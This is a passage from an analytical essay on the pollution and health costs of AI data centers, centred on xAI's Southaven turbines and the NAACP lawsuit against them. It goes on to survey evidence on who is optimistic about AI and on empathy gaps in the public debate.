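Many residents were already in poor health. Reuters found that estimated asthma rates were higher than the county's in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles of the turbines. The turbines are too new to explain this, but people with asthma are more sensitive to nitrogen dioxide, so the exhaust probably does more harm here than it would elsewhere. The American Lung Association also gave both counties an F for ozone pollution between 2022 and 2024.

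Qiang and colleagues estimate that the plant causes about 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Using a more recent study of how deadly fine particles are would raise the estimate to about 8.5 deaths. The particles form over several hours as the exhaust drifts, so about half of the deaths occur more than 150 km from Southaven. Mississippi has 18% of the deaths, Tennessee 35% and other states 47%.

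The estimate leaves out ozone and the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, such as childhood asthma, so it misses some of the harm most likely to affect the plant's neighbors.

Power from the grid also causes deaths. Per unit of electricity, Colossus 2's turbines do about 3.6 times as much damage through nitrogen oxides as the regional grid. When Qiang and colleagues also counted sulfur dioxide and soot, which come mostly from coal plants, the turbines and the grid did about equal damage. If Colossus 2 had used the grid instead, roughly the same amount of harm might have fallen on people outside Southaven.

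### The permit dispute

A plant that could emit more than 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year normally needs a federal air permit. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines were exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said temporary turbines above the emission thresholds still need permits, according to Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026). The EPA has since said it is considering more flexible rules for portable units.

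The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. xAI says that the turbines are exempt and that it relied on the state's advice. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, defended the company to Gaffney: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal." In June the Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that limits on the turbines could harm national security because Grok supports military operations. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department can end the lawsuit.

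The court has so far refused to end the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi. It turned down a Justice Department request on October 19, and on October 30 Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own request for dismissal (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" and that the regulator's opinion doesn't bind the court. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*).

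Mississippi has made its own agreement with the company. The agreement bars new temporary turbines after July 15, 2026, and between March and July 2027 the company must remove most of the temporary turbines that lack the best pollution control. The state has also approved 41 permanent turbines at the site under stricter limits, and environmental groups are challenging that permit.

### Why most of the turbines lack the best control

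*Selective catalytic reduction* uses a catalyst and ammonia to turn most of the nitrogen oxides in exhaust into nitrogen and water. Some of xAI's turbines have it. Those without it produced 78% of the plant's electricity between April and July but about 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting it to every turbine would prevent 88% of the deaths.

Whether the control looks worth the money depends on how long the regulator expects a turbine to run and whose health it counts. Each dollar spent on the control for a new turbine prevents about $1.50 to $1.60 of damage over 30 years, but only about 18 cents over one year. If Mississippi counted only its own residents, each dollar would prevent less than 30 cents of damage even over 30 years. A state has little reason to require the control if it approves turbines for a year at a time and most of the harm falls outside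 its borders, although society would gain from it.

Qiang and colleagues therefore want the emission limit to apply to a turbine wherever it goes. Otherwise, a company can lease the turbine to one site after another, and at each site the emission control will seem too expensive for a short stay.

### From exhaust to illness to dollars

Most data centers draw their power from the grid, so their pollution comes from many power plants. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimated the national health cost with COBRA, an EPA model.

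The first step is to estimate emissions. If data centers use 5% of a region's electricity, Han and colleagues attribute 5% of its power plants' pollution to them, and then add the exhaust from backup diesel generators. The model next estimates how far the wind carries this pollution and how much it raises the level of fine particles in each county. Health studies then provide a way to convert that rise into deaths:

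extra deaths = D × (1 − e^(−β × Δ))

D is the number of deaths a county would otherwise have in a year, and Δ is the rise in fine particles, in micrograms per cubic meter of air. β measures how deadly the particles are. Han and colleagues use a low value of 0.0064 and a high value of 0.0113. In a county with 1,000 deaths a year, a rise of 0.1 micrograms would cause 0.6 to 1.1 extra deaths. The model estimates asthma symptoms, heart attacks and other illnesses similarly.

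The last step is to put a dollar value on the harm. Qiang and colleagues' figures work out to about $11 million per death. This value reflects how much money people will give up to reduce small risks of dying, and nobody is billed for it. If 100,000 people would each pay $110 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, preventing one death among them is worth $11 million.

Han and colleagues estimate that data centers had a health cost of $6.7 billion in 2023, including about 430 deaths. This was equal to 44% of what data centers spent on electricity. They project a cost of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion in 2028, depending on how fast data centers grow. These figures cover all data centers, not only those that run AI. The 2023 cost was only about 1.3% of the health cost of all the fuel burned by American power plants, factories and buildings that year. Under the 2028 projections, the share would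 rise to between 2% and 3.5%.

Both the 2023 estimate and the forecast are uncertain, and the forecast is less reliable. COBRA's emission data reflect regulations as of May 2018, and the power supply has changed since then. Assigning data centers an average share of each region's pollution can also be misleading if their extra demand keeps a particular coal plant open.

### Rich and poor neighbors

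Power plants account for 92% of the 2023 health cost and backup generators for only 8%. The two often affect very different people.

In Virginia, companies regularly test the diesel generators at their data centers. If the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, somewhat more than they did in 2023, the health cost is $220 million to $300 million a year. The cost per household is highest in Fairfax City ($99) and Falls Church ($58), and Loudoun County ($30) is also in the top ten. These are some of the wealthiest places in the United States, and professionals who use AI all day may well live there.

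Several of the counties where power plant pollution costs the most per household are in West Virginia, a much poorer state than Virginia, with coal plants that help supply Virginia's data centers. In the worst-affected county, the cost is about $330 per household a year, roughly seven times the national average of $47. But coal plants also supply other electricity users, so data centers add to pollution that people nearby were already breathing.

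Memphis fits an older pattern in where companies put power plants. UCLA's *Pollution from unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) connects the dispute with a 2022 study by Lara Cushing and colleagues. In the 1930s, federal mortgage maps rated some neighborhoods "hazardous", many of them Black. Cushing's team found that these neighborhoods were more likely to get a fossil fuel plant in later decades than neighborhoods rated one grade better.

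Pollution from data centers doesn't always fall on poor or Black neighborhoods. The evidence that it falls on these neighborhoods is stronger for power plants than for the data centers themselves. If more companies build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, Southaven will become more typical than Loudoun County.

### Does water use strain dry places?

Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centers had used about 66 billion liters this way in 2023. The power plants that supplied them used about 800 billion more. Together that is about 0.2% of the fresh and salt water that Americans take from rivers, aquifers and the sea. Most of the water Americans take is returned after use, while the water data centers use evaporates. Their combined share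 of the water that Americans use up is therefore larger, though still small, at about 0.6%.

The writer Andy Masley has argued in essays such as *The AI water issue is fake* (2025) that these figures should end most of the worry. He points out that even in Maricopa County, the desert county around Phoenix, golf courses use about 30 times as much water as data centers. He also found an error in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which said that a planned Google data center in Chile could use more than 1,000 times as much water as a community of 88,000 people. The data center would have used less water than the residents, and Hao acknowledged that her figure came from confusing units.

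Masley is right about the national total and about Phoenix, but data centers can still use a large share of a town's water. In The Dalles, a town of about 16,000 people in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Bloomberg News found in 2025 that about two thirds of the data centers built or planned since 2022 were in areas where water was already scarce. A data center in such an area doesn't necessarily cause shortages, since it can use recycled water or a cooling system that evaporates very little. But these cooling systems often need more electricity, which may mean more pollution near a power plant.

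xAI promised Memphis a plant that would clean wastewater for cooling, so that its data centers would draw less from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. Local officials never secured a binding agreement, and xAI stopped construction with the plant partly finished. A local water group says finishing it would cost another $100 million, which is less than Anthropic pays for the two sites in three days. SpaceX's AI division has told the city that work could restart in early 2027.

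### What one prompt uses

In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* (2025), Masley argues that people who want to reduce their own footprint should forget about chatbots and look at travel, heating and food. Figures from AI companies support him. Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of cooling water. Their figures and the national averages give these totals for someone who sends 50 prompts a day:

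| | One prompt | 50 prompts a day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 watt-hours | 4.4 kWh |
| Cooling water at the data center | 0.26 milliliters | 4.7 liters |
| Water used at power plants | 1.1 milliliters | 20 liters |
| Health cost | $0.000009 | 17 cents |

A household that uses 900 kWh a month uses that much electricity in about three and a half hours. The water for the whole year is about a twelfth of what an average American uses at home in a day. In 2024 The Washington Post published an estimate that writing a single 100-word email with GPT-4 used 519 milliliters of water, about 400 times as much as a prompt in the table. That estimate was for an older model and probably overstated the water use even then.

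Google's figures describe a typical prompt from 2025 and leave out training, images and video. An AI agent that works for hours uses far more electricity. But even a task that used 1,000 times as much as that prompt would add less than a cent in health costs, so one person who gave up AI would do almost nothing to protect people near power plants.

### How a tiny cost becomes a large one

Qiang and colleagues' emission figures imply that the Southaven turbines powering Colossus 2 produced about 590 megawatts on average between April and July. At 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, that would be enough to answer about 59 billion prompts a day, or 50 each for nearly 1.2 billion people. The real number is much lower because Colossus 2 also trains models.

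Each of those users would be responsible for about 4 cents of the $49 million in yearly damage, too little to give any one of them reason to feel guilty. But all of the exhaust comes out in one place, where 116,000 people, about one for every 10,000 users, live with much more nitrogen dioxide than before.

Masley's figures are therefore useful to a person deciding whether to send a prompt, but not to a regulator deciding whether a plant needs a permit, because the regulator's decision affects all of the exhaust at once. That decision can also help residents at no noticeable cost to users. If pollution controls removed 88% of the damage and those 1.2 billion people covered the whole cost, each would pay only a few cents a year.

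### Why carbon is a different problem

Gas turbines also emit carbon dioxide, which warms the climate by the same amount wherever it is emitted. Its damage is spread over the whole world and lasts for centuries, while the harm from nitrogen dioxide depends on who is nearby and which way the wind blows.

Reducing data centers' carbon emissions doesn't necessarily reduce the health costs of their pollution. Han and colleagues simulated a large technology company moving work between its 13 American data center locations. When locations were chosen to minimize carbon, emissions fell by 7% but health costs rose by 3%. When they were chosen to protect health, health costs fell by 26% and carbon emissions by only 1%.

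The carbon may do more damage in total. The company's data centers were responsible for 6.6 million tons of carbon dioxide a year and about $390 million in health costs. At $190 a ton, the EPA's 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide, the emissions would cost about $1.25 billion. Divided equally among everyone alive today, that is about 15 cents each. But people in hot, poor countries will probably bear more than an equal share, and many of those affected are not yet born.

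A company can offset carbon emitted in Mississippi by paying for a wind farm that replaces a coal plant in Kansas. The climate benefits as much as if the company had cut its own emissions, and people near the coal plant get cleaner air, but the Logsdons still live beside the turbines in Mississippi.

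## Whether people's circumstances explain their optimism

Collinsworth's psychological claim is that people welcome AI because they feel sheltered from its harms. Surveys can test this *privilege explanation* and two others. The privilege explanation predicts that people with high incomes, senior positions or secure jobs will be more hopeful about AI. The *exposure explanation* predicts that people will worry more if AI can do their tasks, whatever they earn. The *familiarity explanation* predicts that people who use AI will worry less, perhaps because they have seen its limits or learned to profit from it.

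These explanations are hard to separate because well-paid people often have exposed jobs and also use AI a lot. But in some comparisons they predict different things:

| Comparison | Privilege | Exposure | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low earners | High earners more hopeful | High earners more worried | High earners more hopeful |
| People with more and less education | More educated people more hopeful | More educated people more worried | More educated people more hopeful |
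| Beginners and senior staff with similar tasks | Beginners more worried | No difference | No difference if both use AI equally |
| Change over time as AI use spreads | No clear prediction | Worry rises | Worry falls |

The answers also depend on what pollsters ask. The same person can expect AI to help her, hurt her neighbors and reduce the number of jobs.

### Income and security

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 American adults in February what effect AI would have on them personally over the next 20 years. They did the survey for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. The answers, in percent, were:

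| Group | Positive | Negative | Equally positive and negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 23 | 31 | 27 | 19 |
| Upper income | 34 | 24 | 31 | 11 |
| Middle income | 22 | 32 | 28 | 16 |
| Lower income | 17 | 32 | 23 | 27 |
| Men | 29 | 27 | 27 | 16 |
| Women | 17 | 33 | 27 | 22 |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 20 | 37 | 30 | 12 |
| Ages 65 and over | 17 | 28 | 23 | 29 |
| White | 21 | 33 | 27 | 18 |
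| Black | 20 | 26 | 26 | 27 |
| Hispanic | 23 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| Asian | 41 | 20 | 29 | 10 |

Upper-income adults (roughly, those in families of three with incomes above $155,600 a year) were twice as likely as lower-income adults to expect a positive effect from AI. The gap isn't explained by the many lower-income adults who were unsure, because among people who gave a definite answer, 44% of those with lower incomes expected a negative effect, compared with 27% of those with upper incomes.

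These figures support the psychological claim that privilege makes optimism easier, but not the stronger claim that optimism requires privilege, at least if privilege means a high income. About one in six lower-income adults expected to benefit, and most upper-income adults did not give a clearly positive answer.

Upper-income adults were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. Only 23% expected the effect on society to be positive, while 33% expected it to be negative. At least 11% of them must therefore expect AI to be good for them without expecting it to be good for society. Evidently, some people who expect to gain from AI do not ignore its costs to others.

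Other polls show a similar income gap. Edelman (2025), in *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom*, describes a poll his communications firm ran in five countries. Among the poorest quarter of Americans, 65% expected generative AI to leave them behind, compared with half of middle-income Americans and nearly half of high-income ones. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that in the firm's larger 2026 survey, 54% of low-income workers expected to be left behind, compared with 31% of high-income workers.

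Income is only a rough guide to job security, since a well-paid contractor can lose her work at short notice. In Edelman's poll, which covered job security more directly, half of employees said that growing job security would motivate them to embrace AI, compared with 21% who said the threat of insecurity would. These are people's own predictions, and they may be wrong about what would persuade them.

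Racial differences in optimism don't fit the privilege explanation well. White Americans have higher incomes on average than Black and Hispanic Americans, but they were no more hopeful. Asian Americans were the most hopeful group, and Gottfried and colleagues found that this difference remained after accounting for gender, age, income and education.

### Education and exposure

Americans with postgraduate degrees are more likely to worry about AI causing job loss than those with a high school education or less, which suggests that privilege doesn't fully explain optimism about AI. The *Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026), based on a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, found a gap of nearly 10 percentage points between the two groups. Overall, 64% of respondents worried about job loss, the most common of the 20 fears listed.

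Anthropic sees this as a sign that people worry more when AI can do their work. That is plausible, but education is only an indirect measure of how much of someone's work AI can do, and the question seems to cover job losses in general. A professor might worry about her students' prospects while feeling safe in her own job. The 64% also includes people who are only slightly worried, because Anthropic counted everyone who chose 2 or more on a five-point scale.

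A better test compares people by occupation. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) draws on open-ended interviews in which Claude users described their hopes and fears to an automated tool. About a fifth raised concerns about economic displacement. Anthropic compared these answers with the share of each occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. For every 10-point increase in that share, the proportion who said AI was replacing their role, or soon would, rose by 1.3 points. People in the quarter with the highest shares mentioned this threat three times as often as those in the quarter with the lowest.

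Early-career users were also much more likely than senior ones to worry about displacement. Among users who identified who gained from their higher productivity, 80% of senior professionals named themselves, compared with 60% of early-career workers. This fits the privilege explanation, since senior people have more power to keep what they gain. But AI may also be able to do more of beginners' work. In a later Anthropic survey, people estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do. Estimates from people in their first year of work were about 10 percentage points higher than those from people with at least 15 years' experience.

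Users in the highest- and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains. The gains among the lowest-paid users lend some support to the view that AI helps people who have least, though some of these gains came from projects outside their jobs. For example, a delivery driver was using Claude to start an online shop, and a landscaper was building a music application.

These interviews are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They covered only people with personal Claude accounts who chose to take part. Claude inferred people's occupations, career stages and worries from what they wrote, and most people were never asked about these things directly. Only about a quarter of the interviews indicated who benefited. The interviews could also exaggerate the link between exposure and worry, because a programmer who talked mostly about work had more chances to mention a threat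 to it than a teacher who talked about recipes.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its users benefit, which is a reason to be careful with the findings about gains. It is less of a reason to doubt the findings about worry, because those do little to promote the company.

Comparisons between industries fit the exposure explanation less well. In Edelman's poll, technology employees embraced AI at work by 3.5 to 1, although AI can do much of their work. Transportation employees rejected it by 2 to 1, perhaps because they were thinking of self-driving trucks. But technology workers also tend to be better paid and to use AI more, which may also explain the gap.

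### Whether using AI reduces worry

The best evidence for the familiarity explanation also comes from the Anthropic Public Record. Of people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Anthropic suggests that people may learn from experience how to work with AI or what it can't do.

The gap could also exist if using AI had no effect on worry. Suppose half of people with secure jobs and three quarters of people with insecure ones are worried, whether or not they use AI. If 84% of daily users and 20% of non-users have secure jobs, then 54% of daily users and 70% of non-users will be worried, as in the survey. Well-paid workers do use AI far more than low-paid ones, but the real difference in job security between daily users and non-users is probably smaller than in this example, so job security is unlikely to explain the whole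 gap.

Temperament may matter too. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives were less worried than other people about every harm on Anthropic's list. But nearly two thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public, so many were probably enthusiastic before they tried AI. They were still about as likely as everyone surveyed to want the government involved in AI (74% compared with 71%).

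Some fears do seem to come more from imagining AI than from using it. In the same survey, 56% of people worried that AI would leave them or others unable to think for themselves. About a fifth of those who worried said that losing access to AI would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

Gottfried and colleagues found that people who had heard more about AI were more hopeful about its effect on them, but no less worried. Of those who had heard a lot, 29% expected a positive personal effect and 31% a negative one. Of those who had heard a little, 17% expected a positive effect and 31% a negative one, and more were unsure.

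In the 81,000 interviews, the AI users whose work had sped up most were among the most worried about their jobs. This fits the exposure explanation, because a person who can finish a day's work in an hour may wonder how long anyone will keep paying her for a full day. People whom AI had slowed down were also worried. Some were artists and writers who found the tools too rigid to help them but still feared losing clients to AI.

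Anthropic got a different result in a survey that began in April 2026. It asked roughly 9,700 Claude users directly about their work and linked their answers to records of how they used Claude. Compared with other users, those who most often handed whole tasks to Claude said AI could do more of their work. They were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding another job.

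One possible reason is that some of them keep the gains from using AI. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, and in the earlier interviews the managers who reported large gains were mostly entrepreneurs. People who run their own business can hand a task to Claude without worrying that a boss will notice. People who were already enthusiastic about AI may also delegate more. Anthropic found much the same pattern after accounting for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is a weak measure of enthusiasm.

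Some users who felt safe did not assume that others were. More than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60%, and on average people worried more about others' jobs than their own.

### Young people and the spread of AI

Familiarity does not easily explain young Americans' views of AI. About two thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, but Gottfried and colleagues found that young adults were the most likely to expect harm from AI. Among them, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society as a whole and 14% expected a positive one.

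Their worry has also grown as AI use has spread. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 31% in 2021. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%. Only 9% of all adults were more excited than concerned, so the enthusiasts Collinsworth criticizes are a small minority.

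Other polls found the same change. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Semafor reported that the share among all adults was nearly four in ten, up from 31% a year earlier. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in less than a year. Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that worry also increased among workers while more of them used AI frequently.

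This trend is weaker evidence against the familiarity explanation than it looks. If using AI every day at work made a person 16 percentage points less likely to worry, and another tenth of Americans started using it that often, the share who worry would fall by only 1.6 points. News of layoffs or more capable models could easily raise it by more than that. According to Pew Research Center, the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years rose by 7 points between 2024 and 2026, to 71%.

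Polls disagree about whether young people are more worried about jobs than older people. In May 2026, CBS News found them somewhat less likely to foresee job losses, and suggested that familiarity with AI might be why. But in Pew's June survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, about the same as people aged 30 to 64 and more than the 63% of those 65 and over. Young people's pessimism makes sense if security affects optimism, because many are trying to start office careers in which employers are hiring fewer beginners.

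### Men and women

Men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, 50% and 47%, but women were much less hopeful in the February survey. Men were somewhat more likely to use chatbots daily, 27% compared with 20%, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap in attitudes.

Both the privilege and exposure explanations could account for part of the gap in optimism between men and women. Women do more exposed work than men, and they make up most of the clerical workers who are both exposed and poorly placed to cope with losing their jobs. But Pew has found similar gaps between male and female AI experts and between teenage boys and girls. Most teenagers don't have careers to lose yet, so differences in current jobs can't explain the whole gap.

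The gender gap may also explain part of the link between handing whole tasks to AI and optimism. Women were only 12% of the respondents in that survey, and they delegated less than men in similar occupations. If men are more hopeful for other reasons, people who delegate more may be more optimistic partly because more of them are men.

### Mathematicians without secure jobs

Early-career mathematicians have more education than almost anyone, but few have permanent jobs. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

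Brandenberger and colleagues, who are graduate students at MIT, observe that the public debate has mostly involved famous mathematicians speaking "from the safety of a secure job". One of their respondents feared that a university would rather spend 2,000 on AI than 40,000 a year on a postdoc. Another expected hiring to become a class struggle between people who could and couldn't afford the best models. Of the respondents who used an AI subscription, 62% paid for it themselves.

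Education doesn't protect people from worry if their work is exposed to AI and their jobs are temporary. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to either, since most respondents used it in their research. But the survey can't show whether the worry comes from exposure or job insecurity, because it didn't include tenured professors, who do similar research with much more security.

The sample was also informal, because Brandenberger and colleagues asked people they knew to pass the survey on. Students who were anxious about AI may have been more likely to answer. Some were reconsidering their careers for reasons other than job prospects. One said they didn't enjoy doing the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might prefer to leave even if they could compete, and a tenured professor could feel the same way.

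### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more hopeful than the American public. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to The Next Web (2026). Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of a yearly report on AI, gives more detail:

| Expectation | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
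| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| More jobs over 20 years | 19% | 5% |

Experts also expect AI to spread faster. They predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public predicted 10%. The public's greater pessimism therefore does not come from expecting more use of AI at work than experts do.

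This gap is consistent with both the privilege and familiarity explanations, since many experts have good jobs because of AI and they know the technology well. They may also have entered the field because they were hopeful about AI. Their tasks are highly exposed to it, so the exposure explanation predicts more worry than they express. These explanations don't show whose forecast is better. Experts know more about what AI can do, but that doesn't necessarily tell them how employers will respond.

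### Why poorer countries are often more hopeful

Within the United States, richer people are more hopeful about AI, but people in poorer countries are often more hopeful than people in richer ones. In Edelman's poll, 54% of people in China embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, while 17% of Americans embraced it and 49% rejected it. Brazilians were also much more enthusiastic than Americans, Britons or Germans. These results fit Arora's argument that people in poorer countries have less to lose from AI and more to gain.

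Familiarity with AI could also explain some of the difference. In 2025, more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they used AI at work at least semiregularly, compared with 58% across all the countries surveyed, according to Stanford HAI. But Nigeria's figure is so high that it probably describes only people with internet access and office jobs. If so, the surveys may be comparing relatively privileged people in poor countries with ordinary people in rich ones.

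Trust in government also differs between countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and in Indonesia it was 76%. People who expect their government to limit AI's harms have more reason to be optimistic, whatever their income.

People in hopeful countries also worry. In India, the share who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while the share who said they were excited rose by 2. Anthropic found that Claude users in lower-income countries were more worried about job loss.

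### Which explanation fits best

The privilege explanation best fits Americans' expectations about their own lives, as long as privilege includes seniority and job security as well as income. It accounts for why higher earners are more optimistic and why young people are pessimistic even though they use AI a lot. But income only weakly predicts any one person's view, and the explanation doesn't account for the differences by race or between countries.

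Exposure to AI helps explain which well-educated, well-paid people are worried. It probably matters most when combined with job insecurity. A tenured mathematician who watches AI prove theorems can still expect to be paid next year, but a postdoc with the same skills can't. A janitor may have little job security but also little reason to worry about being replaced by a chatbot. If this is right, we would expect people to worry most about losing their own work when their exposure is high and their security is low, as with beginners in office jobs and research. The surveys are consistent with this, but none measured both exposure and security well in the same people.

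Familiarity may reduce some fears, and Edelman found that people trusted AI more when it had helped them understand complex ideas. But the difference between users and non-users would also appear if secure and enthusiastic people were more likely to take up AI.

### How to settle it

A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show whether their views change after they start using AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans some of the same questions in early 2026 and again that summer, and sorted the answers by how often people used AI. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to follow each person's answers, because the average view of heavy users can change when new people join the group, even if nobody changes their mind. They would also need to record each person's tasks, savings and type of contract.

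Academic hiring would be a useful test of whether job security makes people more optimistic about AI. A postdoc who gets a permanent post still does the same kind of work with the same AI tools. If she becomes more optimistic than equally qualified people who narrowly missed out, security is probably the reason.

The best way to test whether familiarity with AI changes people's hopes and worries would be a randomized experiment. Researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users free access to AI and training, then survey everyone six months later. If regular use really lowered the share who worry from 70% to 54%, an experiment with about 140 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the same chance of detecting a drop from 65% to 60% would take nearly 1,500 people in each half. A workplace experiment like the one by Dillon and colleagues could include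 these questions at little extra cost.

Researchers can't randomly assign wealth or seniority, but they could randomly assign some protection against financial loss, such as by promising some workers in jobs exposed to AI a year's pay if they were laid off. If those workers became more hopeful about AI than colleagues with the same tasks and tools, that would be strong evidence that feeling protected makes people optimistic.

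## Empathy gaps in the public debate

Well-paid and senior people tend to expect more good from AI, but that doesn't show that they misunderstand what it does to others. A secure person might know exactly what a layoff is like and still think AI is worth it. Collinsworth's claim that optimists disregard the people who are harmed is partly psychological, and psychologists have studied similar failures for decades, though rarely with AI in mind.

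### What an empathy gap is

George Loewenstein, an economist who works on psychology, used the term *empathy gap* for people's tendency to misjudge a state they are not currently in. Someone who has just eaten underestimates how much hunger will affect her tomorrow, and someone free of pain underestimates what another person would do to escape it. Other writers have extended the term to cover failing to understand what life is like in different circumstances, such as being out of work. Unemployment lasts for months and involves money and status as well as feelings, so experiments on hunger and cold are only a rough guide to how people misjudge it.

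Having been in the same state doesn't reliably help people judge how it feels. In 2011 Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loewenstein asked people how painful being held in a cold cell would be. People with an arm in ice water gave higher ratings than people with an arm in room-temperature water. But people who had taken their arm out of the ice water ten minutes earlier gave about the same ratings as the room-temperature group.

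Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) had people read about a man who couldn't find a job and ended up selling drugs. People who had once been unemployed and got through it judged him more harshly than people who were unemployed at the time or never had been. A senior manager who lost a job twenty years ago may therefore be less patient with a laid-off clerk than a colleague who has never lost one.

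People can also overestimate how bad someone else's situation is. Peter Ubel, Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson described in 2003 how healthy people rate life with a disability or chronic illness as worse than the people living it do.

People can approve of a harmful change for reasons other than an empathy gap. A manager who replaces ten clerks with software may not know that they are still out of work, which is ignorance that telling her could correct. She may understand their situation and not care, which is indifference. Or she may understand and care but think that cheaper service for thousands of customers matters more, which is an honest disagreement about a trade-off. She has an empathy gap if she knows they are out of work but imagines unemployment as something like a long vacation.

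### Why AI's costs are easy to overlook

People who use AI notice the time it saves them, but many of its harms fall on people who can't be identified. No doctor could tell which early deaths the Southaven turbines have caused. A graduate whose job application gets no reply can't tell whether AI is the reason, so even she may not think of herself as someone it has harmed.

Some of AI's benefits are just as hard to see, such as the cancers that a delayed tool would have caught, so critics as well as enthusiasts can go wrong by overlooking people who appear only in statistics.

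A well-known psychological explanation for this neglect is that people respond more to one identified person than to statistics, but the evidence for it has weakened. In 2007 Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions. When Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no such difference. A 2016 meta-analysis of many earlier studies had already put the average effect close to zero.

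A simpler and better explanation seems to be that people can't respond to harm they never hear about. Much of the problem would then be ignorance, which is easier to correct than an empathy gap.

### People's own jobs and other people's jobs

People consistently see AI as a bigger threat to others than to themselves. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 70% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Poland Insight's *AI Won’t Replace Me* describes a representative survey of Poles in which perceived risk rose steadily from "you and your close ones" to someone in the same city, a fellow citizen and anyone in the world. Education and professional status made little difference to the pattern, so it isn't limited to privileged people.

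A nurse who thinks AI will change other people's jobs more than hers may be right, so this gap in expectations is not necessarily a bias. In *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues (2025) also found this gap among 201 people they recruited through social media, and they call it a bias. The gap was largest in health care, law and public administration, and smaller among people who knew more about AI.

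The Phoenix Center, a think tank, argues in response to similar figures from Pew that nobody can call workers too optimistic without knowing their true risk. If AI eliminates one job in ten, then among 100 workers who expect fewer jobs overall but expect to keep their own, all are right about the overall decline and 90 are also right about their own jobs. US employers seem to have cut hiring more than they have dismissed people, so workers who foresee fewer openings but feel safe in their own jobs have mostly been right so far.

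People in these surveys rate the risk to others higher than their own, so the surveys also don't show people overlooking that risk. The surveys don't measure how bad people think a job loss would be for someone else, which is where an empathy gap would appear.

German tax advisors seem to underestimate the risk that automation poses to their staff. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) compares their beliefs with an expert estimate of the share of tasks that machines could do. For tax clerks, 99.3% of the advisors gave a lower figure than the experts, but 97.7% also did so for tax advisors. They doubted the technology in general, not just its ability to do the clerks' work. The experts' figure is also only an estimate.

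### Whether richer people are less compassionate

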